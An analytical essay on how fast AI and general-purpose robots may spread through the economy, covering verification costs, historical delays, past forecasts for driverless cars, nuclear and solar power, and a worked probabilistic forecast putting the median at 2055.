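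**AI's price is falling unusually fast.** The price of a given level of AI performance has been falling by a large factor each year. Steam power took about 150 years to become eight times cheaper per horsepower. A firm that finds AI too expensive this year may therefore be able to afford it next year.

AI is only part of the cost of a physical machine. Suppose a robot costs $40,000 a year to own, maintain and supervise, including $4,000 to run its AI. A tenfold fall in the price of AI saves $3,600, or 9% of the total, and later falls can save at most another $400. Spending the same $4,000 on better AI may bring a larger benefit, because the robot would need less supervision. Software updates also weaken one old reason to delay buying. Farmers who expected better tractors had good reason to wait, but a robot's owner can download improvements, as long as the hardware is good enough to use them.

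### Checking the work as a new bottleneck

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey thinks the benefits of AI may spread more slowly than those of computers did (*AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, 2026). He points out that AI can produce convincing mistakes, unlike a spreadsheet, which doesn't make up its arithmetic. Someone accountable for the result therefore has to check it, and needs much of the expertise that AI was supposed to replace. Frey calls this burden the "verification tax".

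Including the cost of errors that the checker misses, the net saving on a task is:

net saving = time to do the work - time to check AI's version - (chance of a missed error × time to fix it)

Suppose an engineer needs 10 hours to draw up a wiring plan and 4 hours to check one made by AI, with a 5% chance that the check misses an error the engineer would not have made. If fixing that error on site takes 50 hours, using AI saves an average of 3.5 hours (10 - 4 - 2.5). If the fix takes 200 hours, using AI adds an average of 4 hours.

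In one experiment Frey cites, an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support workers by about 14%, in a job with standard tasks and easily judged answers. In another, experienced programmers working on their own projects took about 19% longer with AI, partly because they had to review and correct its code. The programmers used tools from early 2025, so their result is a poor guide to how today's AI affects programming speed. But Sarma and colleagues note that the programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster, so surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them could be badly wrong.

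Checking AI's work should take less effort where a machine can do it. A scale can show whether a robot has packed the right number of parts, but a bad weld inside a beam may stay hidden until someone X-rays it or the beam fails. Frey also expects audit trails, insurance and professional standards to develop more slowly than AI models. If so, AI should spread first to physical jobs with quick, cheap tests and reach work on bridges and aircraft much later.

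### Which delays more intelligence could shorten

The table applies the argument to the historical causes of delay. The ratings are judgements, because nobody has yet measured how much AI shortens most of these delays.

| Cause of delay | Example | Could more intelligence shorten it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning layouts and training staff | Factories changing to unit drive | Yes | AI can design and teach at many sites at once |
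| Unreliable software | Driverless cars before 2020 | Yes | AI that learns from fewer examples needs less practice on the road |
| Crude hardware | Early steam engines and tractors | Partly | AI can design and simulate, but engineers still have to build and test prototypes |
| Proof of safety | The 275 million miles needed to compare death rates | Partly | Simulation helps, but some rare failures appear only in long use |
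| Equipment already paid for | Water mills | Partly | A much cheaper machine justifies an earlier switch, but old equipment stays cheap to run |
| Low wages | Tractors before 1940 | Partly | Better robots save more labour, but office workers who lose their jobs may push manual wages down |
| Interlocking systems | AT&T's telephone exchanges | Partly | AI can plan all the changes together, but crews still have to install them |
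| Missing networks, factories and parts | Rural power lines, gear reducers for robots | Partly | AI can improve planning, but people or robots must still make and install everything |
| Biological waiting | 28 days between vaccine doses | No | The body responds at its own pace |
| Disputes over who bears the risk | American aircraft contracts in 1940 | No | Better information doesn't remove a conflict of interest |
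| Public refusal | Protests against West German reactors | No | Voters can reject a machine that works |

Most of the decades of delay in the historical record come from causes in the "partly" rows. Biological waits are usually short, and Congress settled the main dispute over aircraft contracts within months. Public refusal is the exception, because it can last as long as voters want. The disagreement over speed is therefore largely about how much of the delay in the "partly" rows AI could remove. Past speeds would remain a good guide if it removed a tenth, but not if it removed nine tenths.

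Money and urgency have shortened several of the same delays without AI. Companies cut years from vaccine development in 2020, and wartime builders finished rubber plants in months. AI might therefore help partly by making ordinary projects run more like emergency ones. If so, the wartime record is closer to an upper limit for the early years than to a starting point. To go well beyond it, AI would have to do something money couldn't, such as supply millions of skilled managers.

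### Choosing a reference class

A forecaster who wants a base rate has to decide what AI resembles. The forecast depends heavily on that choice, because the plausible classes of technology spread at very different speeds.

| Reference class | Past speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | Roughly 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity to have a large economic effect, 15 for computers | Only three cases, timed in different ways |
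| Industrial equipment | Median growth duration of 27 years for technologies adopted mainly by firms | Most of these machines could not learn new tasks |
| Consumer software | Generative AI reached half of working-age Americans in two and a half years | Counts people who use it at all, and needs no new machines |
| Extra workers | The five leading American aircraft firms grew from an average of 3,500 employees to over 100,000 in five years | The government paid, and the workers already existed |

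The computer figure comes from a Goldman Sachs economist quoted by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption*. The sequence of 80, 40 and 15 years can't support a prediction of about seven years for AI, because the periods are measured differently. The steam figure runs from a patent to a peak contribution, while the electricity figure runs from the first power stations to a productivity surge.

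The class an AI system belongs to can also depend on its job. A chatbot that writes a builder's invoices is consumer software, and a driverless lorry is industrial equipment. A robot that took spoken instructions and learned a new task in an afternoon would have more in common with a new employee. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with electricity suits most of today's AI in physical industries, while Binder's growth model assumes machines like that robot. Much of the gap between their forecasts comes from different assumptions about when, if ever, machines will become that adaptable.

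### History or capability

Some of the dispute is about history and measurement. AI Futures Project thinks hours of use are a poor measure of importance, because the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. Narayanan and Kapoor respond to claims of record-breaking growth by pointing out that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months but apparently took about another year to reach 200 million. Both sides could accept all these numbers and still disagree about which ones matter.

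Productivity statistics don't settle the question either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds measurable gains in narrow tasks but only early, mixed evidence of gains across whole economies. Slow diffusion would produce that pattern, but so would the early years of a technology that later transformed the economy, as electricity did.

The larger disagreement is about capability. In November 2025 the two camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that learns, adapts and works independently at least as well as the best people, and does almost everything they can do, but faster and more cheaply. Both camps agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, with industries handing over tasks gradually. They also agree that strong AGI deployed within the next decade would not be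 a normal technology.

They disagree about whether anyone can build it that soon. Narayanan and Kapoor think it will require long experience in the real world, which would limit the pace. The forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* interprets Narayanan's comments as describing a gradual, continuous path to AGI, or something very like it, over the next few decades. *AI 2027* predicts that companies will get there mainly by automating AI research. Newman similarly reduces the slow view to a prediction that there is no fast path to AI general enough to break the pattern of past technologies, and a choice by people to keep supervising AI even when it is tempting to stop.

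In May 2026, Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged growing evidence that AI agents can work on some kinds of task for very long periods with little or no human help. This evidence weakens the case for predicting slow progress in software, where AI can test its own work cheaply. It is weaker evidence about robots, which have to learn from slower and more expensive trials.

Even strong AGI would not by itself determine how fast factories change. The joint statement describes it as "humans in the cloud", which could not do physical work such as laying bricks. AI Futures Project accepts that industrial uses face more barriers, especially where firms must build robots and refit factories, although it thinks AI can help overcome them. Its scenario depends mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces. The two camps therefore disagree more about AI research than about how long it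 takes to rebuild a factory.

Sarma and colleagues doubt that evidence from today's AI can settle how fast AI will spread, and suggest that people may have to wait and see how well systems far more capable than today's handle real barriers. Industrial robots allow partial tests sooner. Installing a robot has typically cost about twice as much as the robot itself. If AI can remove the barriers to its own spread, that ratio should fall quickly in factories that use AI to plan and program the installation, and those factories should get new production lines running sooner than similar ones that don't.

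## A worked forecast and the record of earlier ones

The table gives seven well-known forecasts of how fast machines would spread that are now old enough to check. Power capacity is in gigawatts (GW), and a large nuclear reactor supplies about one.

| Forecast | Forecaster | Made in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people will ride in driverless cars within five years | Sergey Brin, Google | 2012 | The first driverless service open to the public began in 2020 |
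| Driverless cars will give most Lyft rides within five years | John Zimmer, Lyft | 2016 | Lyft sold its driverless-car unit in 2021 |
| Tesla will have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Elon Musk, Tesla | 2019 | Tesla opened its first small service in 2025 |
| 40 GW of nuclear power in the United States in 1980 | US Atomic Energy Commission | 1962 | About 52 GW |
| 120–170 GW of nuclear power in the United States in 1980 | US Atomic Energy Commission | 1967 | About 52 GW |
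| 3,600–5,000 GW of nuclear power worldwide in 2000 | International Atomic Energy Agency | 1973–74 | About 350 GW |
| 180 GW of solar power worldwide in 2024 | International Energy Agency (IEA) | 2010 | 180 GW by early 2015, roughly 2,000 GW in 2024 |

These famous misses show how forecasts go wrong, but we can't use them to estimate how wrong a typical forecast is. Brin's prediction of first use was three years off, while Zimmer's and Musk's predictions of wide use were off by far more. Six years after Musk's date, Waymo had at least 3,600 cars.

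The Atomic Energy Commission's 1962 forecast was too low. Utilities then ordered many reactors, and within five years the commission had at least tripled its forecast, expecting the orders to continue and electricity demand to keep doubling about every ten years. After 1973, demand grew more slowly, and reactors became more expensive and took longer to build.

The IEA made the opposite mistake with solar power. The world had about 40 GW at the end of 2010, so the IEA's projection of 180 GW in 2024 implied that capacity would double about every six and a half years. It actually doubled about every two and a half years. Successive IEA outlooks projected that yearly installations would stay roughly level, but panel prices fell by almost 90% during the 2010s and installations kept rising. The IEA says its projections show the result of governments' stated policies and are not forecasts, though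 many readers treated them as forecasts.

The nuclear and solar forecasters both assumed that recent conditions would last. The forecasts that proved much too high were for large or safety-critical machines, which needed approval and money for each new site or city. Several also came from people with a stake in the product. The IEA's solar projection, which proved too low, was for a small, standard product that factories could make by the million.

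Factories could mass-produce general-purpose robots, as they do solar panels, but the makers would have to show that the robots are safe around people, as driverless car companies must with their cars. The first useful model could therefore come later than its makers promise, and sales could then grow faster than the early years suggest.

### Current forecasts

Epoch AI released its April 2026 report on robot production with a series of questions on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. Metaculus' *Questions by exmateriae* lists robot questions posted by Yann Rivière, one of the report's two authors. In early December 2026, the combined estimate for when general-purpose robots will be able to build a small house on their own was August 2032. Forecasters gave an 80% chance that an organisation or government will launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing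 before 2031. Only 16 people had answered the first question and 31 the second.

Older questions on Metaculus show how much such estimates move. In October 2025, forecasters gave a 45% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn tasks from video would sell for under $20,000 before 2030. By July 2026 the estimate was 74%. *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (Metaculus, 2024) asked about sales of robots for household tasks before 2031. In November 2024 the median was 4.7 million, with an interquartile range of 1.6 million to 11.3 million. A year later the estimate was 3.5 million.

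That is hard to reconcile with Bank of America's forecast, which Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060*. If shipments grow by the same percentage each year, from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030, they will total about 2.4 million humanoids of all kinds over those five years. The bank expects most of the early ones to go to warehouses and factories.

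Expert panels have mostly forecast economic growth. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and the public. The median respondent in each group expected American output to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with official and private forecasts of about 2%. Even if AI progressed so rapidly that robots in 2030 could help in any home or factory as cheaply and reliably as people, the experts expected growth of only about 4% a year.

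The scenario specified what AI could do but not how many people would use it, so respondents could still allow for slow adoption. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about the economic effects of highly capable AI than about how soon it would arrive.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, model three possible paths to 2030 for Anthropic. They multiply the share of tasks that AI can affect by the share of those tasks for which people actually use it. The second share follows a logistic curve from 10% in mid-2026 towards a ceiling of 100%, so its steepness follows from the 2030 value:

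k = ln(odds of use in 2030 / odds of use in 2026) / 3.5

The odds are the share divided by one minus the share. For the substantial scenario, k = ln(0.667/0.111)/3.5, or 0.51. The last row of the table is calculated this way.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect in 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
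| Output in 2030, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| Implied growth duration of use (years) | 19 | 9 | 6 |

Even in the modest scenario, AI spreads faster than the median technology in Greene and colleagues' data, which took 27.5 years. Such speed is plausible for software. Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the scenarios, and they stop at 2030 largely because they leave out rapid advances in robotics. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answers were close to the substantial scenario.

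Output growth is an awkward measure of how far a technology has spread. The economist Diane Coyle points out in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) that electricity generation is only about 2% of British output, although the whole economy depends on it. The share of manual work that robots do is a more direct measure.

Dwarkesh Patel and the AI researcher Ege Erdil disagree mainly about when AI will become capable enough. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, citing its rapid progress in mathematics and evidence that it is already speeding up AI research. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published two weeks later, gives Erdil's median date for full automation as 2040. Erdil doubts that AI can improve itself very quickly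 with a fixed supply of computing power and data.

Neither forecast comes from a formal model, and both have changed a lot. Early in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025, Erdil expected the full automation of remote work to take about another 30 years. Erdil now expects AI to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed by 2027, so useful robots could arrive soon even if full automation comes late.

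### When a capable robot might exist

State of AI reviewed its own mistaken forecast about humanoid robots and concludes that a robotics forecast must specify whether it concerns capability, repeat deployment, costs or investors' appetite. The forecast below separates when the first capable robot arrives from how long such robots then take to spread. A capable robot here means one on sale that can learn most manual jobs in an ordinary warehouse, factory or building site within days and costs less per hour of work than a person.

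No such robot exists yet. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) found that robots were picking varied goods in warehouses with over 99% reliability, but furniture assembly was still at an early research stage, and few demonstrations showed a robot coping with new objects or places. Speed was a smaller problem. Robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but a robot that works 20 hours a day at a third of human speed does almost seven hours of human work.

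Professional forecasters disagree about how soon this will change. In Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, one calls it nearly inevitable that several companies will be selling competent general-purpose warehouse robots before 2030, while another still considers humanoids experimental. Part of the disagreement is over what holds robots back. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra leans towards thinking that software is a bigger obstacle than hardware. If she is right, a breakthrough in AI could make existing robot designs useful quite suddenly.

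Three dates cover most of this range. The weights are judgements:

- **2030 (30%).** Patel is roughly right about AI, and software is the main obstacle.
- **2035 (40%).** Robots can build a house in about 2032, as the Metaculus forecasters expect, and makers need a few more years to make them cheap and reliable.
- **2045 (30%).** Robots follow the path of driverless cars, which took fifteen years to get from a successful demonstration to a public service, or a little longer.

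### How long the robot would take to spread

Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. To reach 10 million a year, production would have to double 9.3 times (log2(10,000,000/16,000)). If each doubling takes six months, the recent pace for humanoids, that would take 4.6 years. If each takes one year, roughly the pace of American aircraft production in the Second World War, it would take 9.3 years. If each takes three years, the average for all kinds of robot, it would take 28 years.

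Some of those doublings will already have happened by the time a capable robot goes on sale. Suppose factories are then making 1.2 million robots a year, the number Bank of America forecasts for 2030, and that workplaces eventually use a billion. That billion is roughly in line with the bank's forecast of 3 billion humanoids by 2060, with 62% of them in homes, which leaves about 1.1 billion elsewhere.

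On these assumptions, 1% of eventual use is 10 million robots. If production doubles every D years and no robots wear out, the number in use after t years is:

robots in use = 1.2 million × D/ln(2) × (2^(t/D) - 1)

This reaches 10 million after 1.8 years if production doubles every six months, 2.8 years if it doubles every year, and 4.6 years if it doubles every three years.

After that, the robots spread along a logistic curve. Going from 1% of the ceiling to the midpoint, which is half the ceiling, takes ln(99)/k, because exp(-k(t - t0)) = 99 at 1%. The values of k come from the historical adoption data of Greene and colleagues. The fast case uses the trend for the newest technologies, and the slow case uses the median for all technologies. The middle case uses 0.27, the lowest k among the fastest quarter of technologies adopted mainly by firms.

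| Case | Production doubles every | Years to 1% | k | Years from 1% to 50% | Total years | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 6 months | 1.8 | 0.61 | 7.5 | 9 | 25% |
| Middle | 1 year | 2.8 | 0.27 | 17.0 | 20 | 45% |
| Slow | 3 years | 4.6 | 0.16 | 28.7 | 33 | 30% |

These weights are optimistic compared with the historical record, in which only about a quarter of technologies adopted by firms spread as fast as the middle case. Some optimism is reasonable because firms could rent the robots and improve them with software updates.

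The fast case, though, would require factories to make about 150 million robots a year at its peak, before replacing any that wear out. The world's factories make roughly 90 million cars and other motor vehicles a year. The robot figure assumes a ceiling of a billion robots and a k of 0.61, on a logistic curve where the number in use grows fastest at the midpoint, by k/4 of the ceiling each year. The middle case needs about 68 million robots a year at its peak, and the slow case 40 million.

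The fast case also comes close to what Binder's industrial explosion would imply. Yearly doubling corresponds to a k of 0.69, and going from 1% to 50% then takes 6.6 years, compared with 7.5 in the fast case. A reader who finds Binder convincing should therefore give the fast case more weight, but doesn't need a much faster one.

### Combining the cases

Each date in the table is the year when robots reach half of their eventual use in manual work. Each percentage is the product of the two weights, so the 2050 result has a probability of 30% × 45%, or 13.5%.

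| Capable robot on sale | Fast spread | Middle spread | Slow spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2039 (7.5%) | 2050 (13.5%) | 2063 (9%) |
| 2035 | 2044 (10%) | 2055 (18%) | 2068 (12%) |
| 2045 | 2054 (7.5%) | 2065 (13.5%) | 2078 (9%) |

Added up from the earliest date, the probabilities pass 10% at 2044, 50% at 2055 and 90% at 2068. The median is therefore 2055, and the 80% range runs from 2044 to 2068. This forecast leaves out the possibility that nobody ever makes a capable robot that sells. A 10% chance of that would leave the median at 2055 but move the later end of the range to 2078.

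In the middle case, with a capable robot arriving in 2035, robots would reach about 2% of their eventual use in 2040, 10% in 2047 and 90% in 2063. Someone looking at workplaces in 2040 could easily conclude that the forecast had failed.

The next table starts from that case and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Values tried | Date of half of eventual use |
|---|---|---|
| Steepness of the adoption curve, k | 0.61 to 0.16 | 2045 to 2066 |
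| Date of the first capable robot | 2030 to 2045 | 2050 to 2065 |
| Doubling time of early production | 6 months to 3 years | 2054 to 2057 |
| Eventual number of robots | 300 million to 3 billion | 2053 to 2056 |

Varying k moves the result the most, by 21 years, compared with 15 for the date of the capable robot. This order depends on the ranges chosen, and the robot's date would matter more if its range were 2030 to 2070. The eventual number of robots has little effect on the forecast date because early production grows exponentially, but a higher number requires far more factories.

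The calculation also treats the arrival date and the speed of spread as unrelated, although they probably aren't. AI good enough to produce a capable robot by 2030 would probably also be good at planning factories and training staff, which would speed up the robot's spread. Linking the two would make both 2039 and 2078 more likely and widen the range, but might not move the median much.

Once capable robots pass 1% of their eventual use, forecasters could estimate k from how quickly the number doing paid work grows. That number would double about every 14 months in the fast case, every two and a half years in the middle case and about every four years in the slow one. Sales alone could be misleading, because some buyers will only be trying the robots out. State of AI suggests also tracking whether customers renew their contracts, how heavily they use the robots and how often people have to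 step in.
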